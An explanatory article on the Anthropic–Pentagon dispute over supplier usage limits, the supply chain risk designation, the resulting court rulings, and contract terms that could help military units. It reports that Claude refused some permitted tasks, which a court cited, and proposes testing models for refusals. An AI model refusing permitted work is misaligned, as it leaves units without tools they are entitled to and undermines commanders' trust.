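A company that sells the Pentagon an AI model can act as a check by prohibiting certain uses in its contract. The Pentagon rejects this role for suppliers and holds that the law and the chain of command should decide what the military does with a tool it has bought. This position is often shortened to "any lawful use".

Since March 2025, Anthropic had worked with the department under a usage policy written for government, and it signed a $200 million contract that July. In September 2025 the department insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses", according to the company's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Talks collapsed, and on March 4, 2026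 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation bars defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Michael defended the label on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Michael argued that a model weapons developers cannot use puts the supply chain at risk, because they make up much of it.

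Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei says the company accepts that the military makes operational decisions, and that its two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas". He also argues that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

The two sides disagree about what the restrictions were. Michael lists more than the two limits in the petition, and Central Command had used Claude to rank targets, which sounds much like battlefield management. Michael may have been describing older or standard terms. The contract drafts would settle the question, but they are not public.

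The best argument for supplier limits is that a supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than a buyer does. A refusal that costs the company business is also more credible than a warning in its sales material, and Anthropic says its blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars. The best argument against such limits is that the company is unelected. A commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will refuse a task, and a supplier could change its terms for reasons unrelated to the mission.

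Supplier limits are also a weak safeguard. If one company refuses a task, the Pentagon can take it to a competitor, and it signed eight companies for classified work within months. The task may then go to a less suitable model without anyone deciding whether it is a good idea. Congress could decide that for every supplier at once. Because "all lawful uses" covers only what the law permits, a statute on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance would bind the department whichever model it bought. The Senate committee's draft addresses autonomous weapons in detail, but is less specific about surveillance than rival Democratic proposals.

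### The case in court

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have split over the designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down, ruling that it violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon may still choose another supplier but may not use the designation to punish Anthropic in unrelated business.

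In late September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in place. The majority still found enough risk because Anthropic trains the model and could send out updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's note *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It also cited tasks that the model had refused, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. The majority read the law as depending on what a supplier does, not on its motives.

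That reading makes sense for a unit in combat, because a refusal does the same damage whatever the reason. But every AI company trains its models and can update them. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers "every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports the government's reply that the case raises no legal question of wide importance. If Anthropic is right, suppliers will have a reason to keep quiet about their models' limits, and units would lose information they need.

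Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request by early December. Until it does, contractors that built Claude into their products have to plan for both outcomes, and the units that use those products may have to retrain on a replacement.

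### Contract terms that would help a unit

Units would probably gain more from rules about what a supplier must disclose than from settling the dispute over what it may forbid. An Air Force respondent told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, which makes it hard to know when to trust them. A contract could require each supplier to hand over its own test results for the intended use, list the requests its model tends to refuse, and report serious failures found by other customers. A Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon takes a similar approach.

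Other contract terms add work with less obvious benefit. Hegseth's strategy makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it, but that doesn't show how often the model is wrong. The October 2026 contract rules on "unbiased AI" also add paperwork, which presumably falls first on suppliers and contracting staff. The paperwork would be worthwhile if it produced evidence such as error rates on reports in Farsi and in English, but a signed statement that the model is neutral would be of no use to an intelligence analyst.

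Before a model goes to a unit, testers could run a few hundred realistic requests through it and record which ones it refuses. The contract could give the supplier a day to fix or explain any refusal of a permitted task, and the unit could keep a second model ready in the meantime. Commanders would then learn about most refusals during testing, weeks before an operation depended on the answer.
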